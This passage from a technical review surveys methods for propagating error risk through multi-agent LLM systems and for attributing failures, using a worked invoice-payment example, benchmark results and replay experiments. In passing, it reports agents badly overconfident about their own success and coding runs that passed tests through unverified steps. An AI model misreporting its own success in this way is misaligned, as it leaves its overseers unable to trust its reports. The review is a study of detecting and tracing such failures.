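Two earlier methods carry uncertainty forward from step to step, but within the run of a single agent. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, combine the uncertainties $U_i$ of $N$ steps into a weighted root mean square,

$$U = \left(\frac{W_1^2 U_1^2 + W_2^2 U_2^2 + \cdots + W_N^2 U_N^2}{N}\right)^{1/2}.$$

Squaring gives one very uncertain step more influence than a plain average would. The weights $W_i$ are larger when the agent seems to have strayed from the task. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unobserved state from measurements, estimates whether the agent has strayed by using how far each step is in meaning from the question and each action from its result. Zhao and colleagues trained it on steps they had labelled on course, moderately off course or badly off course. They report AUROC improvements of up to 20% over earlier methods. The method produces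 a score for the whole run, not a probability of error at each step.

Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the uncertainty of a decision into an intrinsic part and a part inherited from earlier decisions. For two successive decisions $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, the split is

$$H(Y_2) = H(Y_2 \mid Y_1) + I(Y_1; Y_2).$$

The last term is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing $Y_1$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y_2$. Suppose an agent opens one of two files at random and always reports the figure it finds there. Once we know which file it opened, the report is certain, so $H(Y_2 \mid Y_1)$ is zero. Before that, the two figures are equally likely, and all the uncertainty comes from the choice of file. Estimating this inherited uncertainty requires sampling several alternative decisions at each step. Including it raised the AUROC by 2.3–11% over methods that measure each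 step alone.

UProp counts no uncertainty from an earlier decision that comes out the same way every time, even if that decision is wrong. In the invoice run, if the retriever always returns the old note, the analyst inherits no uncertainty from the retrieval step. Both methods also assume a single sequence of steps, but an agent in a multi-agent system can read messages from several senders.

### PropUQ-MAS

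In *PropUQ-MAS*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use the execution graph, where an agent's output can depend on messages from any number of senders. They assume that an output can be wrong because the agent makes a local error, with probability $u_v$, or because it accepts a wrong message. Sender $p$ is wrong with probability $r_p$, and the receiver accepts a wrong message from $p$ with acceptance probability $\alpha_{pv}$, so the probability that both happen is $\alpha_{pv} r_p$.

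The output is right only if the agent makes no local error and none of its senders misleads it. If all these events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

$$P(E_v = 0) = (1-u_v)\prod_p (1-\alpha_{pv} r_p).$$

Subtracting from 1 gives the rule,

$$r_v = 1 - (1-u_v)\prod_p (1-\alpha_{pv} r_p).$$

An agent without senders has $r_v = u_v$. A program can score those agents first and then work forward through the graph, since each agent's score depends on no other scores except those of its senders. A receiver can have a lower risk than its sender if it makes few errors and accepts few wrong messages, so risk does not necessarily accumulate along a chain.

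### The invoice system in numbers

Suppose the payer now reads the retriever's message as well as the analyst's summary. With invented probabilities, the rule gives the following results.

| Agent | Local error $u$ | Acceptance $\alpha$ | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 0.10 | – | 0.10 |
| Analyst | 0.05 | 0.8 from retriever | $1 - 0.95 \times (1 - 0.8 \times 0.10) = 0.126$ |
| Payer | 0.02 | 0.9 from analyst, 0.5 from retriever | $1 - 0.98 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.126) \times (1 - 0.5 \times 0.10) \approx 0.175$ |

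The payer makes a local error in only one run out of 50, but its estimated risk is nearly nine times as high.

The figure of 0.175 is too high, however, even if every probability in the table is correct. The rule treats the payer's two incoming messages as if they went wrong independently, when in fact the analyst is often wrong because the retriever was. The exact value comes from taking the two cases separately:

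- If the retriever is right (90% of runs), the analyst is wrong with probability 0.05. The payer is then right with probability $0.98 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.05) = 0.936$.
- If the retriever is wrong (10% of runs), the analyst is wrong with probability $1 - 0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.81$. The payer is then right with probability $0.98 \times 0.5 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.81) = 0.133$.

The payer's exact risk is $1 - (0.9 \times 0.936 + 0.1 \times 0.133)$, or about 0.144.

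The gap arises because the retriever's error can reach the payer by two routes, directly and through the analyst. Both messages mislead the payer in 3.6% of runs, compared with only 0.6% if they did so independently. A run with two misleading messages produces only one wrong payment, but the rule counts most of these runs twice, once for each route.

In a simple chain, routes cannot share an origin, so the rule is exact under its other assumptions. Where routes share an origin, the overlap can only raise the estimate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a further dependence, since a misleading context can make an agent both more prone to local errors and more likely to accept bad messages.

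A larger problem for the invoice system is the retriever's 0.10. This figure has to include the chance that the delivery note is out of date, because the graph begins with the retriever, but the local signals can't detect outdated notes. They might give 0.01 for a retriever that copies the note faithfully, and the payer's estimated risk would then fall to about 0.075. Making the document its own node, with the share of outdated notes in the collection as its local error, would help.

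### How well the rule ranks errors

Liu and colleagues tested systems of four agents arranged as a chain, a hierarchy or a mesh. The chain consisted of a planner, critic, refiner and solver. In the hierarchy, a summariser read the answers of three specialists. In the mesh, the agents had no fixed roles. The agents ran on small open models, Qwen3 with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Their tasks were school maths problems (GSM8K), medical exam questions (MedQA) and short programming exercises (MBPP-Plus).

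Besides AUROC, the study reports the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), which measures how much accuracy improves when the riskiest outputs are discarded first. It is 0 if the order is random and 1 if every wrong output is discarded before any correct one.

Compared with the last agent's local signal alone, propagation raised the AUROC for the final answer by a median of 7.3% and the PRR by 41.4%. The averages in the abstract, 6.1% and 47.6%, are for intermediate agents in the mesh. The PRR gains look large partly because some starting values were close to zero. In one case, PRR rose from 0.045 to 0.209, a gain of 361%.

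Propagation lowered the AUROC for final answers in 5 of 72 comparisons. Three of these were with the largest model, including one on maths in the chain, where the AUROC of sequence probability fell from 0.715 to 0.677. Across all comparisons, the AUROC with propagation ranged from 0.498 (about chance) to 0.854.

Propagation is fast, though. On medical questions in the chain, it scored 0.842 and took 1.3 seconds per question. UProp scored 0.650 in 11.3 seconds, and MATU, a method that compares several complete runs, scored 0.718 in 41.4 seconds. Liu and colleagues wrote their own versions of UProp and MATU because no official code was available.

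In one PropUQ-MAS example, a third of 36 sunbathing penguins swim away and another third go into a cave. The planner correctly calculates that 12 remain, but the critic takes the second third from the 24 penguins left after the first group leaves. The refiner and the solver follow the critic and answer 16. The solver's own uncertainty is only 0.10, but PropUQ-MAS gives it a risk of 0.738.

This worked largely because the critic had assigned its own message an uncertainty of 0.75. If it had assigned 0.05 and nothing else had changed, the solver's risk would have been about 0.35.

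### What the acceptance scores add

Nobody can observe $\alpha_{pv}$ during a run, because nobody yet knows which messages are wrong. Liu and colleagues ask each agent, after it writes its output, to rate from 0 to 1 how much it relied on each incoming message. These ratings matched the agents' behaviour. When the sender was wrong, receivers repeated the error in 5.0% of the cases with the lowest ratings and 97.3% of those with the highest.

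Even so, the ratings account for little of the improvement. With Qwen3-8B and stated confidence, propagation raised the AUROC by an average of about 0.10 across nine combinations of layout and task. When Liu and colleagues ignored the ratings by setting every $\alpha$ to 1, the average gain was still about 0.09.

The gain could also have another explanation. A hard question makes all four agents less sure, so their combined scores measure its difficulty better than the last agent's score does, even if no error passes between agents. A comparison with a plain average of the four scores would help separate the two effects.

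The ratings may also record agreement as reliance. A receiver that independently makes the same mistake as the sender will probably report that it relied on the sender's message. In another of the study's examples, a question about hours worked by painters, two specialists who had seen only the question both wrongly divided the hours by the number of painters. Agents built on the same model may often make the same mistake independently. The removal test would distinguish agreement from reliance.

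There is also a mismatch between the rating and the quantity it stands for. $\alpha$ is the chance of accepting a message if it is wrong, but the rating describes a message that the agent has already accepted or rejected. If the receiver is discerning, its acceptance is some evidence that the message is right. Suppose the sender is wrong 20% of the time, and the receiver accepts 90% of correct messages and 30% of wrong ones. Of the messages it accepts,

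$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8 \times 0.9} \approx 7.7\%$$

are wrong. With a rating near 1, the rule would put the inherited risk at 20%.

### IE-Prop and receivers that correct errors

In PropUQ-MAS, reading a message can never make the receiver more reliable. If the payer spots the analyst's mistake and checks the table, its risk falls to $u_v$ at best. Ganguly and colleagues remove this limit in IE-Prop (Interaction-Effect Propagation). For each message the method learns two effects on the receiver, $\delta^{(0)}$ if the sender is right and $\delta^{(1)}$ if the sender is wrong, and weights them by the sender's estimated risk:

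$$\hat r_v = \sigma\Bigl(b_v + \sum_p \bigl[(1-\hat r_p)\,\delta^{(0)}_{pv} + \hat r_p\,\delta^{(1)}_{pv}\bigr]\Bigr).$$

Everything inside the outer bracket is in log-odds, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the total back into a probability. The starting value $b_v$ comes from a local signal.

Take a receiver with $b = -1.5$, which by itself means a risk of about 18%. Its only sender has a risk of 0.3, and a correct message lowers the receiver's log-odds of error by 0.4, so $\delta^{(0)} = -0.4$. If the receiver tends to adopt wrong messages, $\delta^{(1)}$ might be 1.2, and

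$$\hat r_v = \sigma(-1.5 + 0.7 \times (-0.4) + 0.3 \times 1.2) = \sigma(-1.42) \approx 0.195.$$

If the receiver instead corrects the sender's errors, with $\delta^{(1)} = -0.8$, its risk is $\sigma(-2.02)$, or about 0.117. Raising the sender's risk to 0.6 would lower the receiver's further, to about 0.105. This can make sense, since an absurd figure may prompt the payer to check the warehouse table when a plausible one would not.

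Averaging log-odds is a shortcut for averaging the two probabilities themselves, which would give 0.219 instead of 0.195 in the first case. Ganguly and colleagues prove that this gap is at most the variance of the log-odds divided by $12\sqrt{3}$, or 0.026 here.

A text encoder converts the question, the two agents' roles and both messages into a vector, and a small network maps this vector to the effects $\delta^{(0)}$ and $\delta^{(1)}$. The network learns from past runs in which each agent's output is labelled right or wrong.

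Ganguly and colleagues arranged four agents in a chain, a hierarchy and a fully connected layout in which each agent reads all earlier outputs. Their models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, even smaller than Liu and colleagues'. The table averages their results on GSM8K and MedQA over all layouts and local signals, with 18 comparisons for each model size. The text-only classifier reads the receiver's output but not the messages the receiver was sent.

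| Model size | AUROC gain over text-only classifier | AUROC gain over PropUQ-MAS | PropUQ-MAS did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.02 | 0.08 | 3 of 18 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0 of 18 |
| 4 billion | 0.07 | 0.02 | 9 of 18 |

Incoming messages seem to carry useful information, because IE-Prop beat the text-only classifier in 46 of the 54 comparisons. Its advantage over PropUQ-MAS is less certain. With the largest model, that advantage comes entirely from stated confidence on GSM8K, and the two methods are about level in the other 15 comparisons. In the smallest models, the local signals were sometimes worse than chance. Sequence probability with PropUQ-MAS had an AUROC of 0.382 on maths in the chain, so it tended to rank wrong answers as safer than right ones. Unlike a fixed rule, a trained method can learn to reverse such a signal.

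In the chain, carrying risk over several steps raised the mean AUROC to 0.655, from 0.631 when each receiver used only its sender's local risk.

The two effects may not measure what their names suggest. If $\delta^{(1)}$ describes the effect of a wrong sender, telling the model which senders were wrong should give a better ranking than telling it the opposite. This held in the chain, by 0.271, but in the hierarchy the false information gave the better ranking, by 0.283. Extra training tied the effects to the senders' true states but hardly changed the AUROC in normal use. A negative $\delta^{(1)}$ is therefore not good evidence that an agent corrects errors.

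### Where the labels come from

IE-Prop's dependence on labels is a serious drawback outside question answering. In these benchmarks, nearly every agent proposes an answer that a program can compare with the key, and Ganguly and colleagues dropped training runs in which some agent's message supported no answer. A retriever's search results and an analyst's summary have no answer key, so somebody would have to judge them by hand for an invoice system. Liu and colleagues' method needs no training, but they still needed labels to test the critic and the refiner in their chain. They had GPT-5.5 judge these two agents' messages for 300 medical questions, and people agreed with 92% of its verdicts on a sample of 50.

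Labels from other tasks only partly substitute for labels from the target task. When Ganguly and colleagues trained IE-Prop on two datasets and tested it on the third, they found no reliable difference between it and PropUQ-MAS in seven of nine cases. Each method performed better in one of the remaining two.

### HalluProp: an estimate before the run

HalluProp, the method in *Before Agents Speak* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), estimates each agent's risk before any agent writes anything, using only the question and the agents' role descriptions and layout. A learned filter splits each role into a part that fits the question and a remainder. The agent's intrinsic risk $\pi_i$ rises with the remainder and falls with the part that fits. The probability $t_{j \to i}$ that an error passes from agent $j$ to agent $i$ depends on both agents' roles and on how many links each has.

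HalluProp combines these values with the same kind of rule as PropUQ-MAS. But a communication layout can contain loops, which an execution graph cannot, so the program has to repeat the calculation:

$$h_i^{(k+1)} = 1 - (1-\pi_i)\prod_j \bigl(1 - t_{j \to i}\, h_j^{(k)}\bigr), \qquad h_i^{(0)} = \pi_i.$$

The estimates rise with each repetition and settle towards a limit, and in the tests three repetitions were enough.

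Loops also cause another form of double counting. Suppose two agents read each other, each with an intrinsic risk of 0.1 and a transmission probability of 0.5. One step of the calculation gives each agent a risk of 0.145, which is exact if every link has a single chance to pass on an error. Repeating the calculation raises this to 0.182, because part of each agent's own risk returns to it through the other. Some of this increase is justified if the agents exchange several rounds of messages, but the formula doesn't account for the number of rounds.

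Lin and colleagues tested HalluProp on general knowledge, maths and medical questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, all old models by now. Its average AUROC was 0.846, and an estimate took less than a second, compared with 53 to 308 seconds for four methods that wait for the agents to finish. In a separate test with GPT-3.5-turbo, the AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.669 when they switched off error propagation between agents.

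The score is probably high because the researchers deliberately spoiled some of the role descriptions, with the wrong field of expertise, irrelevant sentences or a tampered style of decision-making, and a method that reads role descriptions can learn to recognise the spoiled ones. Most products would not contain deliberately spoiled descriptions. The researchers' best remedy, which gave the riskiest agent a new role as a cautious fact-checker, raised accuracy to 67.6%, compared with 63.6% for cutting off that agent's outgoing messages. This result probably also depends on the spoiled descriptions, since the remedy replaced some of them.

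In the invoice system, all three roles suit the request. HalluProp runs before the search, so it would give the same estimate whether the collection held the old delivery note or a correct one. It could still help a developer notice a badly written role or a badly chosen team.

### Before, during and after a run

| Method | Earliest point at which it can give a score | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
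| HalluProp | Before the run | Roles, question and layout; labelled runs for training |
| PropUQ-MAS | As soon as an agent has written its output | Local signals and acceptance ratings |
| IE-Prop | Tested on completed runs | Local signals and message texts; labelled runs for training |
| SAUP | After the agent's last step | Step uncertainties; annotated steps for training |
| UProp | After sampling alternatives at every step | Several complete runs |

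IE-Prop and PropUQ-MAS both need the receiver's reply but no later message, so a program could apply either one during a run, after each reply. Only Liu and colleagues propose doing so. Ganguly and colleagues describe IE-Prop as a method for completed runs because it needs the receiver's reply.

A risk score calculated after an agent produces its output can still be early enough to prevent a state-changing action. The program can calculate the payer's risk before it executes the tool call, and hold back the payment if the risk is too high. A score that requires the finished run comes too late to prevent the payment, but it can still help people decide which past payments to review.

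### From a ranking to a probability

The studies of PropUQ-MAS, IE-Prop and HalluProp all measure ranking, meaning whether wrong outputs get higher scores than right ones. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration, which requires scores to match how often errors happen, so that about 20% of the outputs with a score of 0.2 are wrong. Halving a set of calibrated scores makes them too low but leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Calibrated scores can also fail to rank outputs. If 20% of all outputs are wrong, a program that gives every output a score of 0.2 is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't separate wrong outputs from right ones.

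*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports calibration and usefulness separately. For calibration it uses two measures, which for error scores can be written as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar r_b - e_b\bigr|, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (r_i - E_i)^2.$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups the $n$ outputs into bins by score and compares each bin's mean score $\bar r_b$ with the share $e_b$ of its $n_b$ outputs that are wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the actual outcome. To measure usefulness, the paper reports the success rate among the 10% or 25% of steps in which the agent was most confident.

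A good ranking is enough for picking the riskiest 5% of outputs for review. Calibration matters when a developer sets a fixed limit, such as "do not pay if the risk exceeds 10%". It also matters inside PropUQ-MAS, which multiplies its inputs as probabilities. An agent that states 77% confidence but succeeds 22% of the time supplies a $u$ of 0.23 when the true figure is 0.78. This overconfidence lowers the risk estimate. Double counting raises it, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

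The usual way to calibrate scores is to collect labelled runs and fit a curve from scores to observed error rates. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, instead train a simple model on features of the whole run, which improved both calibration and ranking on eight benchmarks. Calibrating each step does not calibrate the run, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Suppose two steps each fail 10% of the time and each get a score of 0.1, so each step's score is calibrated. Both steps succeed in 81% of runs if they fail independently, but in 90% if they always fail together.

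Even a calibrated error probability does not fully measure risk, because it can combine errors with very different consequences. The payer makes an error if it pays for ten missing units or if it withholds payment for a complete order, but the second error may require no more than an apology to the supplier. An error probability of 14% could come mostly from either kind, so the developer has to estimate how often each occurs and how serious its consequences would be before setting a limit.

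## Tracing failures back and predicting consequences

A developer who knows that the payer is wrong in about 14% of runs still doesn't know what to repair, or what a wrong payment would cause. Finding the repair means reasoning backward from a failed run to the steps that caused it, while judging an action before an agent takes it means reasoning forward to its effects. Both tasks require knowing which parts of the system depend on which others, and developers increasingly give both to language models.

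Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Researchers usually define the cause by a counterfactual test: would the run have succeeded if this step had been right? Let $s_1, \ldots, s_T$ be the steps of the run, and let $\tau_t$ be the run that would follow if someone corrected step $t$ and the agents carried on from there. The decisive step is the earliest one that passes the test:

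$$t^* = \min\{\,t : s_t \text{ is wrong and } \tau_t \text{ succeeds}\,\}.$$

### Several causes for one payment

In the invoice run, at least three changes would each have prevented the payment, so it has no single underlying cause. Somebody could have removed the old delivery note. The analyst could have written that a note lists 50 units but that nobody has confirmed their arrival. The developer could have given the payer access to the warehouse table, and the payer could have checked it.

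The formula still gives a single answer, the analyst's summary, which is the earliest wrong step because the note isn't a step and the retriever copied it accurately. Blaming the summary may be fair, but it's a poor guide to the repair. A more careful analyst still couldn't see the table, whereas a check by the payer would guard against every outdated note in the collection. The answer also depends on which correction the tester has in mind. If the analyst had written only "the note lists 50 units", which is true, the payer might still have paid.

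Naagarajan and Streif instead define the decisive step as the earliest change to the system state after which the agent can no longer reach the goal. Any agent could have corrected the error until the money left the account, so under this definition the payer is at fault. A method designed to find errors like the analyst's will score badly on a benchmark that labels steps like the payer's as decisive, even if its analysis of the run is entirely correct.

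Correcting one step at a time can also fail to identify any cause. Suppose two analysts misread their notes independently, and the payer pays if either of them reports a full order. Correcting only one analyst leaves the other's error in place, so the payment still happens and neither error is identified as a cause. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with the Shapley value, which averages the effect of each correction over every possible order of corrections. Here, whichever correction comes first changes nothing and the second prevents the payment, so each analyst gets half the blame.

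Experts also disagree about what caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents MP-Bench, a benchmark for which three specialists independently read 289 runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps marked by at least one specialist, 56.1% were marked by only one and 16.2% by all three. Some of this disagreement reflects different ideas of a good strategy, as when one specialist expects the agents to search the web first and another accepts starting with code. The specialists may also have missed some steps, since the longer runs took about half an hour each to read. The figures count steps rather than runs, so they may understate how often the specialists agreed on the main mistake.

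### Who&When

Most work on automatic attribution starts from Who&When, a benchmark that Shaokun Zhang and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 from teams of agents assembled by an algorithm and 58 from hand-built systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. Agent accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies the marked agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the original step accuracies were 25.5% on the assembled teams and 8.8% on the hand-built systems. Always choosing the last step gets 12% on the hand-built systems.

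Newer methods first work out which steps depended on which. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), one agent turns the log into a graph. Each node contains a few steps, along with their inputs and outputs. An arrow joins two nodes if the later steps reused part of the earlier steps' work in a way connected with the failure. A second agent starts at a suspicious node and works backward, shifting the blame to an earlier node only if the original log supports it.

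*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph of dependencies. Some links follow from the form of the messages, such as the link between a tool request and its result. A model infers others from meaning, such as the link between a retrieved number and a calculation that uses it. DeFA then lists suspicious steps, traces where each came from and what it affected, and has a model choose among them.

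In one DeFA example, the task is to count the films that appear in two top-ten rankings. A web agent retrieves a table at step 12, an assistant compares the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the answer as five, when the correct answer is six. The table listed *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the assistant left it out and counted the eleventh-place film instead. DeFA correctly traces the error to step 16 rather than to step 19, where the wrong number appears, or to the web search, which might also seem a plausible source.

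The table compares both methods with the simplest alternative, which gives a model the whole log and asks for the answer in one go. The last two rows come from Who&When Pro, a larger successor.

| Runs | Model | Method | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, assembled teams | Claude Opus 5 | One reading | 67.2% | 46.4% |
| | | Influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Who&When, hand-built systems | Claude Opus 5 | One reading | 50.0% | 22.4% |
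| | | Influence graph | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, all runs | GLM-5.2 | One reading | 62.5% | 17.9% |
| | | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | GLM-5.2 | One reading | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| | | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The best methods of 2026 identify the exact step in about half of the Who&When runs, and in fewer than a third of those from hand-built systems. The ranking among these methods is uncertain. Bakish and colleagues beat the previous best result on the assembled teams by 3.6 percentage points, which is four or five runs out of 125. Their step accuracy across both sets is about 47%, somewhat below DeFA's 52.7%, but the two studies used different models.

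Some of the early tracing errors came from how researchers presented the log. When Bakish and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent, without adding any information, Claude Sonnet 4's step accuracy rose from 20.6% to 48.4%. Opus 5 gained only 2.4 points, presumably because it can infer the grouping itself. Stronger general models have also reduced the advantage of specialised training. *AgenTracer* trained an 8-billion-parameter model to trace failures, and that model outperformed much larger ones of its time. In Bakish and colleagues' comparison, it reaches 37.3% on the assembled teams, less than Opus 5 achieves in one reading.

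With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single reading of the log picked a step within three steps of the marked one in 72.8% of Who&When runs, against 69.0% for DeFA. This is less impressive for short runs, because a margin of three steps on either side covers most of an eight-step log.

### What the labels measure

To build *Who&When Pro*, researchers took successful runs, replayed each up to a chosen point and injected an error there. According to *ReCast* (2026), they kept a run only if the error made it fail, so each label comes from an experiment rather than a reader's opinion. The collection has 12,326 failed runs from 15 agent frameworks.

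With the same simple method, GLM-5.2 scores 17.9% on one benchmark and 69.7% on the other, so much of the difference must come from the benchmarks. Injected errors may stand out from the surrounding text, as they probably did in the tests of CHARM. The human labels in Who&When may also be debatable, which would lower even a perfect method's score. MP-Bench makes the second explanation plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. The benchmark with injected errors also includes metadata that reveals where the errors were inserted, which could leak the answers to the method being tested. *BLADE* (2026) removes this metadata before testing.

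In and colleagues mostly blame the labels in earlier benchmarks, rather than the models. They asked models to rank suspicious steps and scored the rankings against those of the three specialists, with 1 for a perfect match and most weight on the top of the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on assembled teams, where a random ranking scored 0.31. Blaming the labels seems too generous to the models on longer runs. On hand-built systems, where a run averages 33 steps, the same model scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13.

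A trivial rule can also score well when labels follow a pattern. Most of Naagarajan and Streif's failed τ-bench runs contain no harmful action, because the agent gave up. By convention, the label for such a run is the step where the agent gave up, which is nearly always the last. On three sets of runs, always naming the last step matched the label 67–96% of the time. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, they could confirm a decisive step in only 66. On confirmed failures, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

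How often a decisive step exists varies enormously, from none of 30 airline failures with one model to 87.4% of GPT-4.1's telecom failures on τ²-bench. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that ignores the contents of the run,

$$L = \text{accuracy of the method} - \text{accuracy of the best positional rule}.$$

Their judge models did worse than the last-step rule, partly because they used a different convention for which step counts as the failure. GPT-4o tended to name an early cause instead of the point where the agent gave up. When Naagarajan and Streif explained the intended convention to another judge, Mistral-Small-24B, its accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%.

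The reverse mistake is to name a symptom as the cause. This is easiest to do when the error surfaces far from its origin or when several errors meet. *AgentEval* (2026), which traces errors through a graph of a workflow's steps, got 28% of its attributions wrong. In 41% of the wrong ones, independent failures from several branches had converged on one step, and in another 33% the true cause lay at least three steps upstream. Still, 72% of the wrong attributions pointed to a step directly next to the true cause.

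Finding the source of a failure is harder when the trace records only what agents wrote. If the trace omitted the delivery note, an investigator couldn't tell whether the retriever invented the 50 or copied it. The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) therefore includes the inputs and tool logs available at each step.

### Replaying a run with one change

Someone reading finished logs can only see that a suspicious step and a failure occurred together. Cemri and colleagues found that verification failures are frequent even in successful runs, so a suspicious step can easily accompany a failure without causing it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a causal claim needs an experiment, in which the tester restores the system to its state at some point in the run, changes one thing the agent sees,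 and lets the agents continue.

What matters, over several replays, is the difference

$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{step } t \text{ unchanged}),$$

and the second term is easy to forget. Restarting from step $t$ gives every later agent a fresh chance, so the run may now succeed without any correction. If it succeeds in nine replays out of ten with the corrected summary and in three out of ten with the original one, the estimated effect of the summary is 0.6.

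Replacing each step of a 33-step run in turn and replaying the rest ten times takes $10 \times (32 + 31 + \cdots + 1) = 5{,}280$ further steps, before any control runs. A sensible compromise is to have a model identify two or three candidate steps from the log, and then replay the run only for those. *CausalFlow* (2026) normally re-executes everything after the changed step, but when no working copy of the environment exists, it has to predict the result instead, which loses the main advantage of replay.

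The restored state also has to be consistent with the changed history. If the tester restores the invoice system to a moment after the payment and gives the payer a corrected summary, the correction arrives after the money has gone. The tester has to restart a copy of the system from a point before the payment.

Even a carefully saved copy of an environment may not reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a fixed program of actions, without a language model, in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They saved the environment at 24 points and continued the program from five copies of each. The five continuations always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The copies omitted the current position in the random number sequence that determines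 which tool calls fail. Saving that position too removed every difference.

The final grade was the same in every case, so a developer who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. It may not have mattered here, and the test can't show whether such differences would change a language model's behaviour. But Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that none of the replay methods they examined had published such a measurement. *Causal Agent Replay*, which they consider closest to good practice, has been validated only on two artificial causal models. Exact replay may be impossible with rented models, and the tester then needs many runs on each side of the comparison.

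The comparison can produce clear results when it is feasible. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, in which coding agents fix one bug after another in the same project. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from code restored to a correct state, but 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier work. Someone reading only a log of the later failures would have seen an agent struggling with a bug, not the effect of the code it inherited.

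### Failures in networks of software services

Large websites consist of many small programs (services) that call one another. In a web shop, the checkout might call a stock service, which calls a database. If the database slows down, the checkout fails with a timeout even though its own code is fine. Engineers call the search for the faulty service root-cause analysis.

Tracing failures should be easier in microservice systems than among agents. Monitoring tools record which service called which, so the dependency graph is known. Researchers can also cause a failure deliberately in a test system, for example by slowing down a database, so they know its root cause. RCAEval, part of the thesis *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026), contains 735 failures from three such systems.

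Language models still struggle to trace failures to their causes. In OpenRCA, they must find the cause in tens of gigabytes of logs, measurements and call records, and *DataTrace* (2026) reports that even strong models solve well under half of OpenRCA's cases. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) cites ITBench-AA, a benchmark of company IT tasks by Artificial Analysis and IBM, on which frontier models score below 50%, according to its title. A known graph narrows the search, but the model still has to find the few relevant lines and decide which of several abnormal services went wrong first.

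A correct answer may also be a lucky one, and an engineer who restarts the right service for the wrong reason may not recognise the fault next time. *DataTrace* reports that OpenRCA 2.0, which labels the path from cause to symptom as well as the cause, found that a large share of correct answers had no support in the evidence. *DataTrace* also cites a coding study in which 0.5–23.2% of the runs that passed their tests, depending on the model, did so through chaotic or unverified steps. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) therefore scores 400 cases on the evidence consulted as well as the service named.

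As with agent logs, how the data is presented affects the results. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), models did better when they also received a list of anomalies, a description of the system and better access to tools, though the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* reports that simple programs around a model diagnose better than elaborate hand-crafted agents. Letting the model choose what to inspect may work better than giving it a fixed procedure.

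*DataTrace* applies the idea to data. Its graph records which data items were used to produce others, and the task is to find the defective item. This suits the invoice run better than attributing the failure to an agent, because the graph starts with documents, so the old delivery note can be identified as the defective item.

### Predicting what an action will do

The graph that helps trace a wrong output to possible causes upstream can also show what an action may affect downstream. Suppose the developer decides to delete the old note. The graph might show that a stock forecast and an open dispute with the supplier both depend on it, and that the dispute needs the note as evidence. The repair is itself a state-changing action, and marking the note as outdated would be safer than deleting it. However, the graph shows only where effects could travel, not how serious they would be, and it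 leaves out any dependency that nobody recorded.

Simulating an agent's actions can show their consequences. In ToolEmu, a language model replaces the real tools and generates plausible results. An evaluator then scores the whole run separately for safety and helpfulness. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) writes these scores as $R^s(u, \tau_N)$ and $R^h(u, \tau_N)$, where $u$ is the user's instruction and $\tau_N$ is the sequence of actions and results. Both scores depend on the full run because a call that looks harmless can cause damage several steps later.

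Simulation can also happen during real work. *PROVISO* (2026) focuses on what it calls the commitment point, the moment between the model proposing an action and the program executing it. A controller can try alternative continuations in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, before choosing one. For the payer, one continuation might pay at once and another might query the warehouse first.

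A trial run wouldn't necessarily have prevented the wrong payment. A sandbox would correctly predict that the payment would succeed, the balance would fall by the right amount and the bank would confirm it. The trial would reveal the problem only if the sandbox included the warehouse table and something checked the table against the clerk's condition. Simulating the warehouse with a language model is worse, because the model may read "50 units" in the conversation and invent a table to match.

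A third option is to learn from earlier runs, as *ProbGuard* does when it estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but this works only for harms that resemble past ones. Asking the agent itself what will happen takes the least work, but Kaddour and colleagues' agents were badly overconfident about their own success, which gives little reason to trust their predictions of side effects.

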